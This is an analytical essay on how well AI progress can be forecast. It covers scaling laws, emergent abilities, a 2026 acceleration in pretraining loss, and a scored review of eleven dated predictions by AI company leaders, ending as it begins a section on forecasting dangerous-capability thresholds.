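A year before GPT-4 came out, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that overall loss was highly predictable but particular abilities were not. One example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, which would have been hard to guess from the smaller models' results.

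They also noted that users can ask a language model for almost anything, so its developers cannot list everything it might do, let alone test it all. People discover some abilities only after release. Predictable loss makes a large training run look like a safe investment, so companies may go ahead while knowing little about the abilities the run will produce.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined "emergent abilities" as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed cases occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives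 credit for nearly right answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

As the left column improves steadily, the right column rises late and steeply. A lab that tracked only whole answers would see almost no improvement until p was well above a half, but it could have anticipated the rise by tracking single tokens.

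Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the published cases, and their argument gives forecasters a practical but partial remedy in choosing a finer measure. Someone who wants to use a model for bookkeeping still needs correct totals, so the right-hand column matters most, and forecasting it requires both a good estimate of p and the correct formula linking p to that column. Real errors are also not independent, and finer marking does not always produce a smooth trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this research, concludes that choosing a measure carefully can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

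Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong one 15%. A larger model might give them 30% and 35%. The larger model would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

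### How many tasks scale predictably

A few successful forecasts cannot show how often the method works, because companies choose which ones to publish. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took a fuller set of results. They re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested models of many sizes, and asked how often performance followed a simple curve when plotted against the loss. The usual candidate is

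y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a chosen test text, y is the score on the task, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to be predictable. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped abruptly. The tasks were ordinary, widely used tests, so a few strange examples can't explain the failures.

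The result also depended on choices that look harmless. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. In another comparison, scores on a test of common-sense questions followed an erratic trend in one team's experiments and a clean one in another's, even though some of the training text was the same.

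The 39% figure isn't an estimate of the chance that a leading company's forecast will succeed, because many of the models were small, and a model too weak to attempt a task will show no trend on it. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in another study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, their count shows that a lab has to establish a trend separately for each task.

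Other research is more favourable to the loss as a guide. Models of different sizes tend to have similar abilities if their losses are the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study in which this held even when researchers changed the models' design, settings and way of dividing text into tokens, provided all the models learned from the same data. But companies constantly change their data and try to improve it, so the loss is least reliable for comparing one generation of models with the next.

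### Gains from training after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train the model further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage mattered much less to exam results in 2023 than it does now. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before the further training and 74.0% after it, so a forecast of those scores based on pretraining alone would have been almost as accurate.

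Two years later, a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed much of the improvement in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index. It lists o3 slightly lower, at 147, in April 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 that December.

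OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, according to a chart the company published in November 2026 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A perfect forecast of the loss, made in 2023, would have suggested that almost nothing was going to change.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But he notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A lab can also study how reinforcement learning scales, but it then has to forecast the results of two kinds of training, and the second includes choices about which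 tasks to practise and how long the model may reason.

### The loss trend that broke in 2026

Loss itself can also surprise forecasters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that companies should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures to start the process. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

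METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted OpenAI's figures for 13 models by date and fitted a trend that excluded an unreleased internal model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier trend to November 2026 would have given a predicted loss about 0.10 too high, an error larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

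The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* expresses doubt about this but adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the earliest models. Some acceleration still seems likely, because Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

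Extending a trend over time gives a weaker forecast than a scaling law because it assumes that the company will keep adding compute and improving its methods at the same pace. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the larger computers that had become available in the meantime. This explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026 and doesn't require AI systems to have sped up the research. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would let outsiders separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods.

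If OpenAI only used more compute, its scaling law may have held throughout. But a scaling law describes one way of training, so it may not hold when methods improve. In the worked example, a new method that needs a tenth as much compute for the same loss would lower the forecast for the large run from 1.16 to 1.02. The new method might also change the floor or steepness of the curve, and then the old measurements would be of little use.

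Developers have previously found better training methods than a scaling law recommended. The 2020 study recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, ran more careful experiments and found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Their Chinchilla model was a quarter the size of the earlier Gopher model and was trained on about four times as much text with the same compute. It beat Gopher on most tests. The 2020 curve described how models were trained at the time, but it was a poor guide to the best method available.

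*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what Llama 3 used, so the figures may differ for large models. Even so, a forecaster in 2019 who counted only the growth in compute would have missed most of this gain in efficiency.

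None of this shows that the break surprised OpenAI. Its staff may have run small tests of the new methods, fitted a new curve and predicted each loss accurately, but they could do that only after they had the methods.

The break in the loss also did not produce an equal break in measured ability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own changed trend at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this can raise test scores with little change in the loss. If so, OpenAI improved mainly in one of these ways before 2026 and then more in the other. An index that averages many tests can also hide a jump in a single field, and the mathematics results suggest such a jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would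 appear at which loss.

Pachocki's post nevertheless predicts "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. It doesn't define what would count as transformative, so the forecast can't be scored. It also gives no date for reaching that loss. Going from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the pace since February 2026, or roughly three years at the earlier pace.

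### What a lab can know before it trains a model

Once a lab has settled on a training method and data mixture, it can train small models and use them to forecast the final loss of a much larger one, probably within a narrow range. It can also forecast success on tasks that the small models occasionally complete, if it takes enough samples to measure low success rates and checks that each task has a steady trend. Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on any one task, because some of the errors cancel. However, a company that wants to know when a model will cross a capability threshold usually cares about one or two particular abilities.

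A lab cannot learn much from small models about tasks that none of them ever completes, or about abilities that nobody has thought to test. If the lab has not yet decided how much reinforcement learning to do, it also does not know how capable the finished product will be. It can try the later training on a smaller model and treat the result as a low estimate, but the bet-judging task shows that even the direction of a trend can mislead.

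These limits make a forecast for the next model much stronger than one for the model after that. The next model's method may already exist and have been tested. A forecast for a model two years away includes a guess about what researchers will discover in the meantime, and that guess is more like Lenat's date for the crossover than like OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. If a company published fifty such predictions before each training run, with a probability for each, outsiders could check its calibration after one or two models. They could also see whether its misses were mostly in one direction, which they can't learn from a handful of forecasts published after they succeeded.

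## Dates given by the heads of AI companies since 2015

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss as a number, which anyone with the training logs could check. The heads of AI companies mostly make their forecasts in interviews, essays and letters to governments, using terms such as "AGI" or "90 percent of the code" that listeners can understand in several ways. Such a forecast can be scored only if it resolves, meaning that a fair reading of the words gives a definite answer.

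One way to judge a vague statement is to list its possible readings, drop any that the speaker ruled out at the time, and compare the rest with what happened. If all the remaining readings give the same answer, the statement can be judged true or false. If the answers differ, the best criterion is the checkable reading closest to what most listeners would have understood.

### Eleven statements

Many of the recent statements below come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection in which she also assesses past forecasts. Taylor calls it a convenience sample. The eleven statements here were chosen no more systematically, so a simple count of hits and misses would mean little.

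| Date | Claim | Most reasonable criterion | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla: "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | A Tesla carries passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car | Missed by about eight years |
| April 2019 | Musk: "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year | A million driverless Teslas carrying paying passengers by the end of 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |
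| October 2023 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind: a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | An AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, by the end of 2028 at the latest | Open |
| 2024 | Musk, xAI: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | One system outdoes the ablest people at nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by 10 September 2025 | Missed; the share was about 50% in October 2025 |
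| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | All four parts of Anthropic's definition by the end of March 2027 | Open; partly met |
| 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | OpenAI's own definition of AGI, by 20 January 2029 | Open |
| 2025 | Musk: superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | No person does anything better than the best AI, by the end of 2026 | Not met, with 26 days left |
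| 2025 | Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic: models work alone "for full days" by mid-2026 | Even odds of success on tasks that take an expert eight hours | Probably met |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Research tasks that take a person a few days, under human direction | Met, according to OpenAI; doubtful on a stricter reading |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | A new result that experts accept | Met, and much too cautious |

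### Musk's self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts about Tesla are the easiest to check. In December 2015 he told *Fortune* magazine that the company would have complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. The demonstration never took place. In April 2019 he told investors to expect over a million driverless taxis the next year, because a software update would turn customers' cars into taxis.

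"Complete autonomy" could mean that a car can handle any road and weather a human driver could, or only that it can carry people around part of one city with nobody inside to supervise it. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could stop it, and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. This was ten years after the forecast, which had predicted complete autonomy in two years, so it took about five times as long as forecast by the looser definition and longer by the stricter one.

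Musk's 2019 caveat that regulators would not approve robotaxis everywhere at once does not excuse his missed forecast. At least one state allowed driverless taxis by October 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service to the public near Phoenix. At the end of that year, Tesla's software still required a driver to watch the road, so Tesla had no driverless car for a regulator to approve.

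### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said that AI writing 90% of the code was not far off: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Because he said "may", the second forecast can't be wrong. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quoted it correctly, but a photo caption in the same article left out the "may" and reported Amodei as saying that AI will be writing all code by that time next year.

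The first sentence gives a number and a deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or what counts as code. A little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, examined the possible meanings in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

| Which code | Share written by AI in October 2025 |
|---|---|
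| All professional software | Not known, but well short of 90% |
| All code merged at Anthropic, meaning accepted into a code base that colleagues use | About 50% |
| Code merged by particular teams at Anthropic | About 90% on a minority of teams |
| Everything useful at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Most listeners probably understood the forecast in the first sense, as did Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who answered that same week that AI might write 20 to 30% of code. But nobody can count all the code in the world, and Greenblatt chose the second reading as a charitable one that somebody at Anthropic could check. The forecast was wrong on both readings, unless one counts only selected teams or possibly includes throwaway scripts, and Amodei had mentioned neither.

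Greenblatt estimated the 50% from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's employees, without an official count. The estimate fits what Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, told NPR that month. In Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he said Claude Code wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage because the company was still working out how to measure it precisely.

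In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought his forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he called the 90% figure "absolutely true" of Anthropic and of several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, he said "on many teams", but not uniformly. Greenblatt points out that someone who heard the whole exchange could have understood the situation roughly correctly, but many journalists reported only the first half. An accurate reply would have been that the company was about halfway to 90% and that some teams had reached it.

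Taylor also marks the forecast false, arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That seems the wrong reason, because Amodei forecast a share of code. The forecast should be judged on that share, even if it turns out to be a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

Greenblatt took Amodei's forecast of three to six months to imply a best guess of 4.5 months and about a 65% chance of success within six. He expected the actual time to be 9 to 15 months, which would be 2 to 3.3 times the best guess. If Amodei did believe 65%, his Brier score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, worse than if he had answered 50%. Greenblatt estimated that his own forecast had beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he had given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened.

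By 2026, AI had probably reached the predicted share of code in some form. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a March blog post meant to mock the forecast a year later, instead guessed that AI was by then generating 90% or more of all new lines of code. Company figures are vaguer. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

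Much of the new code was also software that nobody would otherwise have written. If a company's engineers still write 100,000 lines a year and AI adds 900,000 lines of small tools and experiments, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineers' work.

Even real replacement has less effect than the percentage suggests. If writing code takes up a fraction w of an engineer's time, and AI does a share s of the writing at no cost in time, the engineer works faster by a factor of

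1 / (1 − w × s)

With w = 0.4 and s = 0.9, this is about 1.6. Greenblatt reached a similar figure by different reasoning. He guessed that a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made two forecasts about code that are harder to resolve. In January 2025 he told investors that 2025 would be the year of an AI agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer". In April he said that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year. Checking the first forecast requires a test of what a mid-level engineer can do, and checking the second would require Meta's internal records. Even with those records, the word "maybe" would make the second forecast hard to prove wrong.

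### A full day's work

Schrittwieser's forecast is much easier to check because he was extending a published measurement. METR times human experts on more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert hours, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026.

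On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and, in the same update, warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the model's estimated horizon was near or above that limit, and so at least about twice what Schrittwieser's forecast required. His forecast came true on time by the measure he was using.

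An agent with a horizon of eight hours may still be unable to do a professional's job for a day, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the experts it times lack background knowledge, like new hires. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

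Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, forecast a much larger advance for the end of 2026: AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons". No experiment could confirm this, and METR can't reliably measure time horizons of even two full working days. The problem seems to be getting worse. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

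### The research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might totally fail at these goals, so they were targets more than forecasts. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research "under human direction", including work that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. It would have been better to set the definition beforehand than to publish it in the same post as the claim, but outsiders can still use it to test the claim.

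OpenAI published figures for such a test in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The figures cover tasks that its researchers handed to coding agents, sorted by how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
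|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents in the meantime, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

The table has no row for tasks that take a few days, the length in the definition, but a rough extrapolation is possible. If the midpoints of the two bands are three and six hours, the October odds of success fall from 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 at three hours to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 at six, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. A task of three working days, or 24 hours, is two more doublings, which gives odds of 0.54 × 0.63² ≈ 0.21, a success rate of about 18%. By the same calculation, agents succeed half the time on tasks of a little under two and a half hours,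 far below the horizons METR was measuring in May. The most likely reason is that real research tasks are messier than METR's, and an agent that needs one hint counts as a failure here.

Whether OpenAI met its goal therefore depends mostly on how "under human direction" is read. OpenAI had reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Its definition permits that, since an intern would also be expected to ask questions during a three-day task. On this reading, the claim is believable. If "automated" means completing a three-day task without help, the system usually couldn't do it.

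Agents' success depended at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. But in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

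It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its goal for March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. That description would fit a wide range of products. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026. This goal would be easier to judge than the first if OpenAI said now how much of that planning an automated researcher must do.

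### "Very small discoveries"

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small" scientific discoveries in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of systems that could make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it added that it could be wrong.

Six months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important in their field. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into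 days* (2026) lists it among several major results within ten days.

OpenAI's statement was badly wrong as guidance for 2026, though it was literally true, because a system that can settle a famous conjecture can presumably also make very small discoveries. If the Erdős result counts as one of the more significant discoveries, it came about 6 months after the forecast, which had put such discoveries at the start of 2028, 26 months away. That gives an overrun ratio of about 0.25, the largest error towards caution among the eleven statements. OpenAI was forecasting the progress of its own models, whose unpublished results it could see.

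Altman had done better in June 2025, when he wrote in an essay that 2026 would likely bring systems that could figure out "novel insights". Taylor records a bolder forecast from 2024, in which Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. The forecast was wrong and has a Brier score of 0.36. But AI helped to solve one of the seven less than a year after the deadline, so McLau's forecast was much closer to events than OpenAI's official one.

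Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof without a laboratory experiment. VentureBeat's list of November results also includes a "candidate framework" for a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists can't verify in the same way.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) was more guarded, anticipating that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", a claim no outcome could prove wrong. But it also told officials that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", a forecast that can be judged in January 2029.

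The website's version is the one to score, and Anthropic made that easier by defining powerful AI in four parts.

**Intellect.** The system must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI met this standard in mathematics in 2026. VentureBeat also reports proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, a central subject in theoretical computer science. AI has no comparable achievement in biology or engineering, which depend more on experiments. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, whereas Nobel laureates do both themselves. AI therefore meets the requirement in one discipline, arguably two, but not in most.

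The system must be able to use every interface that a person doing digital work uses, including the mouse, the keyboard and the internet. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could move a mouse and type, so a basic version of this ability existed before the forecast. Because the forecast says "all", one awkward accounting program that the model couldn't use would make it false on a literal reading. A fairer criterion would be that the system succeeds about as often as a competent employee on a large sample of ordinary office software.

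The third part, on long tasks, requires a system to reason on its own for "hours, days, or even weeks", as a highly capable employee would. The word "or" means that hours are enough, and METR's measurements support the claim that systems can work for hours. The comparison with a highly capable employee suggests a stricter standard, and a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is well below what an employer would accept from such an employee.

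The fourth part, control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections, has the weakest criterion. A program could meet it by sending one correct command to a pipetting robot or by running a laboratory for a month, which are very different achievements. Without a specific task, this part can't usefully be scored.

The forecast requires a single system with all four properties, and if "early 2027" means by the end of March, under four months remain. Based on public evidence, the forecast would fail today if its first and third parts were read strictly. Still, it is much closer to coming true than most dated forecasts of human-level AI have been near their deadlines. In 1967, by comparison, no program was close to winning the world chess championship.

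Greenblatt worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if powerful AI did not arrive on schedule. Publishing a verdict on each of the four parts in April 2027, with evidence, would address that concern whatever the verdicts were.

### Dates for AGI

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is known for keeping the same date longer than anyone else in the industry. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AGI was unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. In 2023 he still gave even odds by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes an interview in which he did so again.

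The unchanged date hides a large change of mind, which his original numbers make it possible to measure. A log-normal distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. If μ and σ are its two parameters, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Measured from the end of 2011 to the middle of each year, the mode is 13.5 years and the mean is 16.5. These values give σ ≈ 0.37 and a median of about 15.4 years, or mid-2027, which implies about a 54% chance of AGI before 2028.

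Given that AGI had not arrived by 25 November 2026, Legg's old distribution would imply only about a 14% chance of its arrival before 2028. That day, Legg put the chance above 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He had become far more confident than his old forecast implied, presumably because of recent advances in AI.

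Legg may also be predicting an easier event than he was in 2011. He now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The term he used in 2011, "human level AGI", could mean either.

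In a shorter-term forecast in 2011, Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. No single system had all of these by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network published in May 2022, came close. It could caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. If Gato counts as a success, the forecast's overrun ratio is 1.3, which is very good for an eight-year forecast about AI.

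Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been unusually clear about what would count as AGI. In 2025 he proposed as a benchmark that a system invent its own important hypotheses, such as a new Riemann hypothesis, and "not just prove existing ones". He thought this was probably three to five years away. By that standard, which he set before the Riemann hypothesis was proved in 2026, the proof doesn't count as AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that in 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years. The middle of his range was around 2029 both times, so his forecast wait has shortened about as fast as time has passed, unlike the wait for Lenat's crossover, which stayed years away.

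Altman expects AGI during the current presidential term, which is a clear deadline, but he stated no test for whether it has been met. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could serve as the test. His earlier statement, from September 2024, that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" can't be resolved, because he said only that it was possible. Two thousand days would end in 2030 and five thousand in 2038, but even an arrival in 2050 would not contradict the statement.

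Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI have short deadlines. Taylor rates his forecast for 2025 mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Musk then defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything" and promised it by the end of 2026 "for sure". That definition removes the difficulty, because a single intellectual task at which some person beats every AI would refute the forecast. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's engineers still had to help with or take over most of the model-serving code they gave to agents. An unreleased system might conceivably be better, but the forecast has at most a few percent chance of coming true in its last 26 days.

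### How the errors vary with horizon and type of claim

The length of these forecasts alone explains little about their accuracy. The longest were the least accurate in years, since Musk was eight years late on autonomy and Amodei was probably less than one year late on code. Relative to their length, the order is different. Amodei's forecast of a few months overran by a factor of two or three, while Legg's eight-year forecast of a proto-AGI overran by a factor of at most 1.3, if Gato counts.

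The type of claim better explains how accurate the forecasts were. Forecasts of what a model can do on a well-defined intellectual task gave dates that were roughly right or too late, as with Schrittwieser's forecast about a working day and OpenAI's about discoveries. Developers can test a model on such tasks as soon as it exists, and success doesn't depend on anyone else changing how they work.

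AI has come into use later than company heads forecast, because people have to adopt the tool, check its output and trust it with the parts of the job where mistakes do serious harm. Anthropic had built one of the best coding models and had strong reason to use it, but the use of AI in its own merged code still lagged behind its chief executive's forecast. Self-driving cars are an extreme case because they must handle rare situations on public roads, where one failure can kill somebody. Musk probably had a fair idea of how well his cars drove on an ordinary day, but that is a poor guide to how often a person would have to take over.

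Economic effects come later still, and developers have given few dates for them that have already passed. The clearest example is Musk's forecast of a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, when there were none. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The rate was far below that at the end of 2026, but the period runs to 2030, and because he said "could", lower unemployment then would not prove him wrong.

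Early measurements show that AI tools, though already widely used, did not guarantee a large gain in productivity. Michigan Public describes a METR trial in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer to finish their tasks, although they had expected to be faster. In a Danish survey from about the same time, software engineers reported saving 6.5% of their working time. The tools have improved greatly since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to 2026.

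The sample is small and weighted towards striking claims. Taylor notes that people who publish notable near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Planners most need evidence on forecasts that look two or more years ahead, but almost none of those here has reached its deadline, apart from Musk's cars and Legg's proto-AGI. Deadlines still to come include early 2027 for Anthropic's powerful AI, March 2028 for OpenAI's automated researcher, the end of 2028 for Legg's even-odds forecast and January 2029 for Altman's AGI.

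## Forecasting when a model will become dangerous

AI companies also have to forecast their models' dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards include filters that block harmful requests and protection against theft of the model, and both take time to build and test. If a company waits until a finished model shows the ability, it must either hold the model back or release it without enough protection. To avoid that choice, it has to judge before training, or at the latest before release, whether the next model will cross the threshold.

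Company heads who forecast useful abilities in interviews may attract investors. Forecasting a dangerous ability instead commits the company to extra costs and perhaps to delaying a product, which gives it a reason to forecast late or not at all. However, a warning of danger also advertises how powerful the next model will be.

### Forecasting, detecting and declaring a crossing

A company forecasts a crossing when it predicts that a model it has not yet trained or fully tested will have the dangerous ability. It detects a crossing when tests of an existing model show the ability. If the tests are inconclusive, the company can declare a crossing as a precaution and apply the safeguards.

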